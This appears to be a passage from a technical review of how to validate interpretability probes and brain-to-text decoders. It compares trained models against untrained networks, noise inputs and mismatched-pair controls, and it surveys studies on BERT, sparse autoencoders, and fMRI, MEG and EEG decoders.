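These results raise the question of what a probe measures. A trained network does not contain more information about grammar than an untrained one, in the usual technical sense of "information".

Let $T$ be a label, such as a word's part of speech, and let $R$ be the vector from which the probe predicts it. The mutual information between them is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) ,$$

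where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ is what remains once the vector is known. The vector is a fixed function of the sentence $S$ and the word's position in it, and processing data can never add information about something else. So

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S) ,$$

with the position taken as given. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the two sides are equal if BERT never gives two different inputs the same vector, which is almost certain with continuous numbers. BERT then contains exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the original text does.

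Random weights, too, almost never map different inputs to exactly the same vector, so a trained BERT and an untrained one contain equal amounts of information about every linguistic property of the sentence. They differ in how easily a probe can extract it. Encrypted text is an extreme case, because it contains all the information of the original but is useless to a small classifier.

We can see where the difference between the two networks appears by splitting up the probe's average loss in bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* credits this decomposition to Zhu and Rudzicz (2020):

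$$\text{loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{error of the probe} .$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the best possible ones given $R$. The first two terms are the same for the trained and untrained networks, so any gap between their losses must come from the probe's error, which depends on the kind of probe and how much data it has. This explains why Zhang and Bowman could change the gap so much by giving the probe less data.

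Pimentel and colleagues argue that if the aim is to estimate information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex, because its loss gives the tightest bound. Many probing researchers reject this conclusion. Pimentel and colleagues also see no real difference between a probe that finds linguistic structure in a vector and one that learns the task itself. They propose measuring what context adds by comparing BERT's vectors with a version that keeps only the identity of the word. In part-of-speech tagging, BERT gave a higher estimate than this control in only five of eleven languages, so the word alone usually determines its part of speech.

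Their argument is correct, but few researchers use probes to test whether a network preserves its input. Most want to know whether training has arranged the input in a convenient form, and a limited probe is more useful for this than an unlimited one. Researchers must then state the limits, because a different probe or training set can give a different answer.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check how much a probe can memorise. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random label and keep it the same wherever the word occurs. "The" might become a verb and "barked" a determiner. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. Its selectivity is

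$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels} .$$

A probe with low selectivity could have reached its accuracy on the real task by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on part-of-speech tagging.

Control tasks and untrained baselines detect different problems, because a control task replaces the labels and an untrained baseline replaces the network. Suppose a linear probe can read sentence length from a trained network, but would do equally well on an untrained one. An untrained baseline would show this. A control task with random word labels would not, because length isn't a property of individual words. However, the untrained baseline doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise from the trained network.

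Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, because the labels are random and no network could have encoded them in advance. However, the labels depend entirely on word identity, so a network that keeps words easy to tell apart makes the task easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test of selectivity had ranked it the most selective.

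### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a score that includes the effort of learning. Imagine a sender who has the network's vectors and their labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender has to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels, the first small batch costs $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Both sides then train the same probe on that batch and use its predictions to encode the next batch, which costs less if the predictions are good. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. The total is

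$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right) ,$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels, $t_i$ for the number of labels sent after batch $i$, $m$ for the number of batches, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code. One that needs to see every word before it can label it gives a long code, even if its final accuracy is just as high. Voita and Titov also describe a second version that charges directly for the complexity of the probe, and the two agree closely.

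They tried this on ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, with about 950,000 part-of-speech labels and a control task:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity | Code length, real labels (kilobits) | Code length, random labels (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 115 | 717 |

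At the input layer, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, because a word's part of speech sometimes depends on context while its random label never does. But the random labels take nearly twice as many bits to transmit. The best layer also depends on the measure. Selectivity is highest at the second layer, mostly because words are harder to identify there. The real labels take the fewest bits to transmit from the first layer, where the probe is also slightly more accurate.

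Description length improves on the earlier experiments with small training sets because it takes the probe's whole learning curve into account, whereas Zhang and Bowman had to choose how much data to withhold from the probe. Description length alone doesn't measure how much of the ease of extraction comes from training the network, so the analyst also has to compute it for an untrained network and compare the two.

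### Controls in large language models

Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, as in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of methods for studying models' internal workings. Newer studies adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could exploit in their own data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes on hidden states from models' written-out reasoning to predict whether copying a state into another run will help the model solve the task. Earlier states help more often than later ones, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Position can't explain that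 difference, but this check did not include an untrained network.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, also from 2026, describes a control that uses no network and instead gives the classifier counts of short letter sequences from the text. This shows how well surface wording alone predicts the label. The control partly overlaps with an untrained network, but counts over the whole text contain hardly any information about word order beyond neighbouring letters.

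*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's activations for small groups of dimensions that each respond to one recognisable concept, and repeats the search on untrained models with random weights.

| | Score, random weights | Score, trained | Features above the 0.75 threshold with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.608 | 0.801 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.603 | 0.763 | 0 of 175 |
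| Mistral 7B | 0.679 | 0.844 | 11 of 175 |

A score of 0.5 is chance. The study attributes the random networks' above-chance scores to similarities between input vectors that random projection preserves. A second search, without predefined concepts, found only one candidate in the three random networks, and it responded to apparently unrelated words such as "widely", "itched" and "installed". The study used only one random draw per model, but the gap between trained and random weights is large in all three models.

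### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes need labels, so they can only find properties that a researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limitation. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a language model's activations from a long list of units, called latents, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept. Because there can be hundreds of thousands of latents, a second language model usually writes an explanation of each one. Researchers then test whether a model can use the explanation to tell where the latent is active.

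In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model at its starting weights, and with versions whose weights they redrew at random with the trained weights' mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained token vectors. As another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so no token had a consistent vector.

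For the largest model, explanations of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network, while the noise control stayed near chance. Random networks did relatively worse for the smallest model. Common measures of how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations also did not clearly distinguish trained from random networks.

In these examples, each latent follows a single token, which makes it easy to explain. One latent in an untrained network responded to the token "trainers", whether it meant people or shoes. Others responded to "Fest" or "papers". In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the autoencoder has 262,144 latents and the tokenizer has only about 50,000 tokens, so there are enough latents for each token to have its own.

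To distinguish these latents from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of its total activity that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that responds only to "Fest" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained network, entropy rose in later layers. It was generally lower in the random networks and didn't rise in the same way. Noise also produced high entropy, but the explanations of those latents were poor. Only the trained network had latents that responded to many tokens and still had good explanations.

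The random networks' latents are interpretable in a literal sense, since "this unit responds to the word 'papers'" is an accurate explanation, but a high average score isn't evidence of learned concepts. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models, and they tested only one model family. They mention earlier work on chess games, in which autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. A single word is meaningful on its own, while a single chess move may reveal little about the position, so a random network has less meaningful structure to preserve in chess.

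### Surface, syntax and meaning

Probes for surface properties are the weakest evidence of learning. Conneau and colleagues found that accuracy on sentence length even fell as their network got better at translation. But the result depends on the training objective. An LSTM trained to reproduce its input reached 99.1% on length, up from 73.3% before training. A high score for length or word content is therefore little evidence of linguistic knowledge, although an increase during training can reveal something about the training objective.

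Comparisons with random encoders support claims about the grammar of individual words if those claims are about generalisation. A probe can label familiar words correctly from almost any network, so high part-of-speech accuracy is weak evidence when the probe has plenty of training data. The large gaps between trained and random encoders when the probe has 400 training sentences, or 2,000 examples of a morphological feature, are better evidence. They show that training places words with similar grammar close together, so a probe can handle words it has rarely or never seen.

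There is good evidence that encoders learn syntax from training, although raw accuracy exaggerates how much. Bidirectional language models and translation encoders beat untrained networks at supertags, and their advantage grows when the probe has less data. Translation encoders also did better on main phrases. But the benefit depends on the training task, since LSTMs trained to reproduce their input did worse on supertags than untrained ones when the probe had all its data. Pimentel and colleagues also tested dependency labels, which describe how two words in a sentence are related. BERT gave higher estimates than isolated word vectors in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. An untrained BERT also combines words with their context, so it might show part of the same gain.

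The evidence that encoders learn meaning is stronger for words than for sentences. Trained word vectors clearly carry meaning, and replacing them with random ones lowered the scores of Wieting and Kiela's encoders on a sentiment task by 9.3 points. The early probing experiments provide little evidence that encoders also learn sentence meaning, since even SkipThought barely beat chance at detecting a replaced word. Features that respond to one concept across many different words are stronger evidence of learned meaning, because the random language models tested so far have produced almost none. But such a feature could reflect knowledge of which words belong to a topic, without any understanding of what a particular sentence means.

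## Semantic decoding claims tested against random and empty inputs

Semantic decoders are used to find meaning in brain recordings, much as probes are used to find it in a network's activations. Shortcuts are a bigger problem for decoders, because many recent ones contain a language model that can write plausible text without any recording. A sentence like "I went back to the house" shares words with many stories, so it gets some credit on most similarity measures whatever the participant heard.

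Many of these decoders look, in effect, for the text that maximises

$$p(\text{text} \mid \text{recording}) \propto p(\text{recording} \mid \text{text}) \; p(\text{text}) .$$

The last factor comes from the language model and measures how likely the text is. The factor before it measures how well the text explains the recording. If the recording contains no useful information, that factor is about the same for every text, and the decoder returns text that is likely under the language model.

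### What each control can rule out

An untrained-feature control keeps the real recordings but replaces the trained model's vectors with random word vectors or an untrained network's activations. As in encoding studies, it tests whether anything the model learned from text improves the results. It can't show how much of a fluent output came from the language model rather than the recordings, because both conditions use real recordings.

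Replacing the recording with noise or zeros tests whether the decoder uses it. If the score stays the same, there is no evidence that the recording contributed to it. If the score falls, the decoder was using the recording, though perhaps only to pick up eye movements or the loudness of speech. Yang, Duan and colleagues add in their review *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) that a decoder trained on real recordings may fail on noise just because the input is unfamiliar. Training a second decoder on noise from the start avoids this problem.

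The noise should also resemble the recording in every way that isn't under test. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) uses noise with the same mean and variance as the training recordings. It also has a baseline with no neural input, in which the language model generates a sentence with the full decoder's prompt and length limit.

Researchers can also keep real recordings and pair them with the wrong text. *Brain-to-text*, an early study that decoded spoken phrases from electrodes on the brain's surface, shifted the training recordings by half their length and left the labels in place. The decoder still received real brain activity, and each label was as common as before, but the labels no longer matched the recordings. If a decoder trained on correct pairs scores higher than one trained on these mismatched pairs, the advantage must come from the link between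 a recording and its text.

The link between a recording and its sentence need not involve meaning. For example, long recordings go with long sentences, and ordinary shuffling breaks this connection too. To rule out length as the explanation, the analyst has to swap only recordings of equal length.

Noise inputs and mismatched pairs matter most as controls for decoders that write text. When a decoder only chooses between given options, chance accuracy is known in advance, so the untrained-feature control is more informative.

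### Words and sentences from fMRI

Before applying their decoder to sentences, Pereira and colleagues tested whether it could predict GloVe vectors from brain responses to single words it had not seen. Sixteen participants saw each of the 180 words in three formats: in a sentence, with a picture, and among five related words. The researchers held out ten words at a time and checked whether pairs of decoded vectors matched their own words better than each other's. With responses averaged over the three formats, the decoder got 77% of pairs right, against 50% by chance.

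The decoder did slightly better on the 243 sentences than on the 384, scoring 85% for pairs on different topics and 70% for pairs from the same passage. The team ran the 243-sentence experiment after delivering the finished decoder to their funding agency, so they could not have tuned it to those results.

A separate noise control would add little here, because every trial compares the correct pairing with a mismatched one, there is no language model to fill in missing content, and vectors decoded from noise would be right half the time on average. The design also avoids the problem of shuffled splits, since the researchers trained the decoder on one experiment and tested it on others.

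For single words, the result must depend on information the vectors gained from training. If each word had an independent random vector, training on 170 words would not help predict the vectors of the other ten, and expected accuracy would be 50%. The sentence result is less clear, since some sentences may contain words from the training set, and even random vectors would help with those. Pereira and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors or an untrained network, so it isn't known how much of the sentence score comes from repeated words.

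GloVe vectors also reflect properties such as a word's frequency and part of speech, and a decoder could use those instead of meaning. Pereira and colleagues checked the effect of sentence length. Accuracy was about the same whether two sentences had similar or different numbers of content words, with a slight rise for the 1–2% of pairs that differed most.

Position is harder to exclude, because word meaning overlaps with position and word rate in these passages. The decoder couldn't learn sentence positions from single words, but if brain responses change over the course of a passage, that change could still shift the decoded vectors in a way that happens to help. Comparing only sentences from the same place in different passages would test for this.

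The results provide little evidence about how words combine. The target for each sentence was the average of its content words' vectors, so "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would have the same target. Pereira and colleagues got virtually the same results with SkipThought's sentence vectors. The decoder recovered information about which words or topics a person was reading about, and that is enough to explain the study's results.

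### Heard speech from magnetic recordings

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's weak magnetic fields many times a second. In *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) trained a network to match three seconds of MEG with a trained speech model's features for the sound the person was hearing. The network then ranked 1,594 candidate segments. In the best dataset, it ranked the right segment first 44% of the time, compared with 0.06% for guessing, and in the top ten 72.5% of the time. For electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp, the best top-ten figure was 19.1% with 2,604 candidates.

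Recording length is a potential shortcut in this kind of study. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues demonstrated it with a different decoder, which predicted the next token of a sentence from a recording of the whole sentence. They then replaced the MEG with noise of the same duration:

| Accuracy (%) | Real MEG | Noise | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of different lengths | 90.6 | 66.3 | 0.8 |
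| Recordings of equal length | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.05 |

Noise did so well in the first row because the length of a recording helps identify the sentence. This doesn't undermine the result of Défossez and colleagues, whose segments were all three seconds long.

The MEG result held up when the same audit repeated the retrieval task under stricter conditions, with segments of equal length and no speech segment appearing in both the training and test data. On MEG from 27 people, two versions of the original network found the right segment among 1,464 candidates about 40% and 42% of the time, and a newer design reached 44%. On Dutch recordings from 96 people, the newer design reached 22% with 825 candidates. On one EEG dataset, accuracy was below 1% with 388 candidates, which is close to chance.

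The audit also tested pooling the evidence from all segments of a sentence, which raised accuracy from 44% to 52%. This gain shrank when the researchers mixed each recording with MEG from a different segment, and it disappeared when a tenth or less of the signal came from the correct segment. Leaving out a correction for the number of segments in each sentence raised accuracy to 71%, partly by favouring long sentences, so length can again act as a shortcut even when every segment lasts three seconds.

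The decoder chooses between sounds, and the rhythm and loudness of speech could be enough to distinguish them, so these results don't show that it decodes meaning. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) classifies this approach as auditory decoding for the same reason. An untrained-feature control would be especially useful here because a speech network with random weights should preserve a good deal of rhythm and loudness. If retrieval worked almost as well with the untrained network's features, the speech model's training would matter little. There appears to be no published test of this.

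Decoders of single words may look more semantic. *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* lists the words closest to the decoder's prediction when a participant heard or read a given word. For "night", they were "night", "evening", "hour", "week" and "bed". Related words appear partly because the decoder predicts a point in a trained embedding space, where words with related meanings are close together. A decoder that recognised "night" purely from its sound or letters would therefore also list "evening".

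### Continuous language from fMRI

In 2023, Tang and colleagues reconstructed the gist of stories from the fMRI recordings of three people who had listened to them. Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) describe and replicate the method in *The Capacity of Thought*. A language model proposes continuations of the text, an encoding model predicts the brain activity that each would produce, and the decoder keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best matches the recording.

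Tang and colleagues tested whether the brain recording guided the decoded text. According to the review by Yang and colleagues, decoding fell to chance when random numbers replaced the scores for how well each candidate matched the brain data. When Tang's team instead erased the text decoded so far, quality dropped for a while and then recovered, which could not have happened if the decoder relied only on its own earlier text. The team also had people who had read only the decoded text answer questions about the story.

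Text-similarity scores are hard to interpret without such controls. BERTScore, for example, compares texts using a trained language model's vectors, so a paraphrase gets credit even if it uses different words. Suvakovic and colleagues quote a BERTScore of about 0.81 for the original decoder on one story, and their replication averaged the same on three other stories. In the MEG audit, giving the same answer for every sentence, whatever the recording, scored 0.80 with "I don't know" and 0.87 with "the the". Different versions of BERTScore aren't directly comparable, but these results show that a raw score is not very informative. Suvakovic and colleagues don't report a score for text written without brain data in their replication.

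*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from MEG signals* (2023) defines the chance level as the similarity between the story and text that its language model generated with random next-word probabilities instead of those estimated from MEG.

*Simulated transcranial ultrasound of human language cortex* (2026) makes the comparison more precise for a published fMRI decoder trained on 15 hours of recordings. For every 20-second stretch of a story, the decoder's text competes with 4,000 texts that its language model wrote without brain data. If $c$ of those texts are at least as close to the words the person heard, the evidence in bits is

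$$\log_2 \frac{4001}{1 + c}$$

minus the value expected without brain data. For a text whose rank is random, that expected value is about 1.4 bits. The decoder's typical result was 4.6 to 5.7 bits, which means that only around 30 to 60 of the 4,000 texts did as well. Chance text would match or beat the decoder about 1% of the time, so the recordings clearly helped. The measure doesn't show which property of the speech the decoder recovered.

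An untrained-feature control for the method of Tang and colleagues would keep the trained language model that proposes text, but base the encoding model on an untrained network. If the decoded text got much worse, learned features would be contributing something beyond repeated words, position and word rate. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### An fMRI decoder that works without fMRI

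Suvakovic and colleagues also built a decoder that passes fMRI directly into a language model. They kept the weights of Llama-3.2-1B fixed and trained new layers to feed it the brain data. The model also received a few preceding words of text and predicted one word for each two-second brain image. In one test, it had to rank the correct next word above 99 others.

The decoder ranked the correct word first in 42.86% of trials, compared with 1% expected by chance. It scored about 43% with every fMRI value set to zero, and about 0% with the fMRI data restored but the preceding words removed. The language model had been predicting the next word from the previous ones.

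Suvakovic and colleagues had tried to prevent this by hiding half of the text during training. They think the fMRI data still influenced the output, but so unreliably that the output got slightly worse. The test may be too small to support that claim. The reported accuracies for the first choice and the first ten choices, 42.86% and 54.29%, equal 15/35 and 19/35, so there may have been as few as 35 trials. The standard error would then be about eight percentage points, too large to detect a small effect in either direction. The test does show that the headline score isn't evidence of decoding.

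Zeros are unfamiliar input for a network trained on real scans, which could have explained a drop in the score. The score didn't drop, so this objection doesn't apply here.

### EEG-to-text models on noise

Another group of decoders uses EEG to try to reproduce the text a person is reading. Most use ZuCo, a dataset that combines EEG with eye tracking, so the models can receive separate EEG features for each word. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) found two problems with the published scores, which had looked promising.

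A text generator writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the previous tokens. With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct previous tokens at every step, even if the model got them wrong, so the model only has to guess the next token. Nobody could use a decoder that needs teacher forcing in practice, because the correct text would have to be known in advance.

The other problem was the lack of a noise baseline. Jo and colleagues trained models on either EEG or random numbers and tested each model on both kinds of input. No sentence appeared in both the training and test data. The table shows BLEU-1, roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the correct sentence.

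| Language model | Trained and tested on EEG | Trained and tested on noise |
|---|---|---|
| BART, correct earlier words supplied | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Pegasus, correct earlier words supplied | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| T5, correct earlier words supplied | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| BART, using its own earlier words | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus, using its own earlier words | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5, using its own earlier words | 16.6 | 15.5 |

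Teacher forcing accounts for most of the apparent success, and the models score about as well with noise as with EEG in every row. Without teacher forcing, T5 scores slightly higher with EEG than with noise, but the difference is only half a point on a second combination of reading tasks, and the study reports no margins of error.

The failure is obvious in the generated sentences. For a review that calls a film neither particularly good nor monstrous, the BART model generated "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Part of the training data came from Wikipedia, and without teacher forcing the models often began with "He was", whatever the person had read. With teacher forcing, EEG and noise inputs produced the same words for this review. The team later published the work in a journal as *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis*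 (2025).

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, extended the comparison to eight models and also found no significant difference between EEG and noise on ZuCo. They blame the data more than the models, because EEG from the same person changes from day to day and ZuCo doesn't repeat sentences across sessions. They therefore recorded a new dataset, COFETT, in which participants read sentences and then silently recalled them. Each sentence appeared either 4 or 16 times over eight days.

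The study measured the correlation between vectors predicted from EEG and the vectors of the correct sentences, rather than evaluating generated text. On COFETT, the eight models' correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.17 with EEG and from 0.01 to 0.07 with noise. But each model's noise score on COFETT matches its ZuCo noise score to the last reported digit, although the two datasets contain different sentences. The study may have reused the ZuCo values, in which case COFETT has no noise control of its own.

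Even if the difference is real, it was measured on sentences that had already appeared in the training sessions. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of recordings directly and found that recalling the same sentence mattered only slightly, while the person and the day mattered much more.

The noise results show that the high ZuCo scores were not evidence that the models decoded text from EEG. EEG may still contain information about language, and Yang and colleagues caution against extending the results to heard or imagined speech or to future models.

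### Matched noise in MEG-to-text

Yang and colleagues' review collects newer results that do include noise controls. Landau and colleagues provide the most useful comparison, running three decoders on MEG from one person listening to Sherlock Holmes stories. They trained the decoders on more than 60 hours of recordings and tested them on 172 sentences from a held-out session.

Their own decoder predicts one vector for the meaning of a whole sentence, then turns it into text. BrainECHO instead produces text from an intermediate representation of the sound. The third method, by d'Ascoli and colleagues, predicts individual words and requires the start time of each word. All scores are on a 0–100 scale.

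| Decoder | BLEU-1, MEG | BLEU-1, noise | BERTScore, MEG | BERTScore, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence meaning | 10.0 | 8.6 | 83.0 | 81.9 |
| Sound (BrainECHO) | 6.1 | 5.6 | 82.8 | 82.5 |
| Single words | 19.0 | 7.2 | 82.0 | 79.4 |

The sentence decoder has the highest raw BERTScore of the three, and the word decoder has the lowest. If we subtract the noise scores, the word decoder has by far the largest gain on both measures. It also gets the most help from information outside the signal, because the correct word timings show how many words there were and when they occurred, even if the input is noise. But it has these timings with both real and noise inputs, so the timings alone can't explain its gain.

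The gains of the other two decoders are small. BrainECHO's BLEU-1 advantage of 0.5 points is less than the typical variation between its training runs. The sentence decoder's advantage is somewhat clearer, and it grows to 6 points when Landau and colleagues measure similarity in the embedding space that the decoder learned to predict. That measure favours their method, which they partly acknowledge by calling for better standard measures. All of these results come from one participant, so they may not generalise to other people.

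Another reason Landau and colleagues included noise was that they could not check whether the public model that turns vectors into text had been trained on the Sherlock Holmes books. If it had, it might produce convincing Holmes sentences from any input, including noise, so the subtraction would remove most of that benefit.

Noise controls can also miss a decoder that only recognises which familiar sentence a recording belongs to. Such a decoder would beat noise because it uses the recording, but it couldn't decode a sentence outside its training data. It could still score highly on a test like the one Yang and colleagues report for BrainECHO, which reached a BLEU-1 of 89.8 on an EEG dataset when they held out participants but not the text. The difference between 89.8 and 6.1 can't be due to the text alone, since the datasets and recording methods also differ.

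The review gives one result with mismatched recordings, from MindSpeech. Four people silently composed sentences around words they saw on a screen, while sensors on their heads used light to track blood oxygenation. Llama-2 then continued a given text with the help of the brain data.

| BLEU-1 | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Participant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recordings | 26.5 | 30.8 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
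| Shuffled recordings | 22.4 | 25.3 | 18.9 | 20.6 |

The improvement was significant for three of the four participants, so the recordings probably contributed something. But shuffled recordings gave more than 80% of the score for every participant. Most of the score therefore came from the given text and the language model. Yang and colleagues also recommend a baseline that uses only the prompt, which would show what the text contributes without brain data.

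### Claims, controls and outcomes

The table lists only controls that use noise, zeros, random scores or mismatched pairs, because there appears to be no published untrained-feature control for any of these claims. For the claims that passed, it is therefore unknown how much the decoders depend on what a language or speech model learned. The design of the study in the first row implies that its word result needs learned vectors, but this doesn't extend to its sentence result.

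| Claim | Score | Control and its score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and sentences from fMRI, Pereira and colleagues | 77% of word pairs; 81% and 85% of sentence pairs on different topics | Mismatched pairs, built into the test: 50% | Supported for word content or topic; untested for how words combine |
| Heard speech from MEG, Défossez and colleagues | 44% of segments, from 1,594 candidates | Guessing: 0.06%. In a later audit with a different decoder, equal-length noise was near chance | Supported for identifying speech; untested for meaning |
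| Story reconstruction from fMRI, Tang and colleagues | BERTScore of about 0.81 on one story | Random scores in place of brain data: fell to chance | Supported that brain data guide the text; contribution of learned features untested |
| Next word from fMRI with Llama-3.2-1B, Suvakovic and colleagues | 42.86%, from 100 candidates | fMRI set to zero: about 43% | Not supported; the score came from the preceding text |
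| Reading text from EEG on ZuCo, retested by Jo and colleagues | BLEU-1 of 8.5 to 16.6 without teacher forcing | Trained and tested on noise: 9.1 to 15.5 | Not supported for the models tested |
| Silently recalled sentences from EEG (COFETT) | Correlation of 0.09 to 0.17 | Noise: 0.01 to 0.07, possibly copied from another dataset | Unresolved; familiar sentences only |
| Heard sentences from MEG, word decoder | BLEU-1 of 19.0 | Noise: 7.2 | Supported in one person, with word timings supplied |
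| Heard sentences from MEG, sentence-meaning decoder | BLEU-1 of 10.0 | Noise: 8.6 | Small gain in one person |
| Heard sentences from MEG, BrainECHO | BLEU-1 of 6.1 | Noise: 5.6 | No clear gain |
| Silently composed sentences, MindSpeech | BLEU-1 of 19.1 to 30.8 | Shuffled recordings: 18.9 to 25.3 | Small gain in three of four people; no prompt-only baseline |

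## Choosing and reporting an untrained baseline

The decoding studies seem to have no untrained-feature controls. Adding one would require choosing which parts of the network to leave untrained, because researchers use the word "untrained" for quite different networks. For example, the untrained networks in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) have random layers but keep their trained word vectors and trained final normalisation. Readers couldn't tell this from a results table that lists only an "untrained model".

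### Six baselines

| Baseline | What it shares with the trained model | What a higher score for the trained model shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights redrawn | Architecture, tokenizer, width | Training helped, through word knowledge, context or both |
| Trained word vectors, random layers | Also the learned word vectors | The trained layers do more than mix word vectors at random |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | Architecture, tokenizer and the exact set of weight values | The arrangement of the weights matters, and not just their size |
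| Random word vectors of equal width | Vocabulary and number of features | The model offers more than the identity of each word |
| Random projection of simple stimulus properties | Those properties and the number of features | The model offers more than those properties |
| Same architecture trained on something else, such as code | Architecture, tokenizer and the general effects of training | The benefit depends on training with natural language |

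Redrawing all the weights measures most directly what training adds, but the network still contains a tokenizer fitted to text. Parra lists the learned tokenizer among the things a random transformer already supplies. That study fitted its tokenizer to equal samples of English stories and four kinds of code and used it in every network, so the tokenizer's contribution cancels out of the comparisons. A researcher could measure that contribution by adding an untrained network that reads single characters, but this would also change the number of tokens per sentence, and therefore the network's signals of position and length.

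Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing the layers above them makes sense when a claim is about context, but this baseline can be too easy to beat. In the morphology experiments by Acs and colleagues, a probe on multilingual BERT's trained word vectors alone reached about 80% accuracy, but only 73.5% with random layers on top. The random layers apparently made the words' features harder to read. The fully trained network reached 90.4%, 17 points above the random-layer baseline but only about 10 above the word vectors alone. A claim about what the trained layers add should therefore rest on a comparison with the stronger of the two baselines.

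Shuffling the trained weights is useful when the original initialisation is unknown. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) permuted the parameters within each stage of 19 audio networks, some of which had undocumented starting weights, and used the networks to predict fMRI responses to 165 natural sounds. Every trained network predicted the responses better than its shuffled version, and no shuffled network outperformed a standard filter model of auditory cortex. The shuffled networks still predicted brain responses that depend on sound frequency fairly well, which the researchers attribute to the architecture, whose input already separates sounds by frequency.

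Ahmed, Downer and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex*, argue that shuffling trained weights can handicap a network. Default starting weights are small, so signals stay in the range where many activation functions are almost linear, and most information gets through. Trained weights are typically larger and, once shuffled, can push signals into the flat parts of an activation function, where different inputs give nearly the same output. Some of the advantage over a shuffled network may therefore come from this loss of information. The argument applies less directly to GPT-2, which rescales each vector before the MLP and uses an activation function that flattens only for negative inputs. But large shuffled weights could make its attention concentrate on a few arbitrary tokens instead of averaging the context.

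Heap and colleagues used an intermediate method, replacing each trained weight matrix with random values that had the same mean and variance. On several measures of their sparse autoencoders, these networks resembled trained ones more closely than networks with true starting weights did. The researchers suspect that the size of the weights is responsible. Training changed that size, so a comparison with this baseline leaves out part of the effect of training. The baseline is a good control for claims about the arrangement of the weights, but not for claims about everything training adds.

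The random projection of simple properties needs a nonlinear step. Suppose these properties are five numbers per sentence, as in the position and word rate baseline for Pereira2018. Multiplying them by a random matrix can produce 1,600 features, but each one is a weighted sum of the same five numbers, so a linear regression gains nothing. Instead, the analyst can compute

$$h = \mathrm{GELU}(zR + b) ,$$

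where $z$ holds the five properties and $R$ and $b$ are random. A regression on $h$ can fit curved relationships, such as a response that is strongest for sentences of medium length. The comparison then gives the simple properties a number of features similar to the network's.

A model trained on other data is the only one of these baselines that also undergoes optimisation, so it controls for changes that almost any training causes, such as growth in the weights. Its tokenizer has to handle the test sentences properly, which was doubtful for the protein models but not for Parra's code models.

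### A procedure

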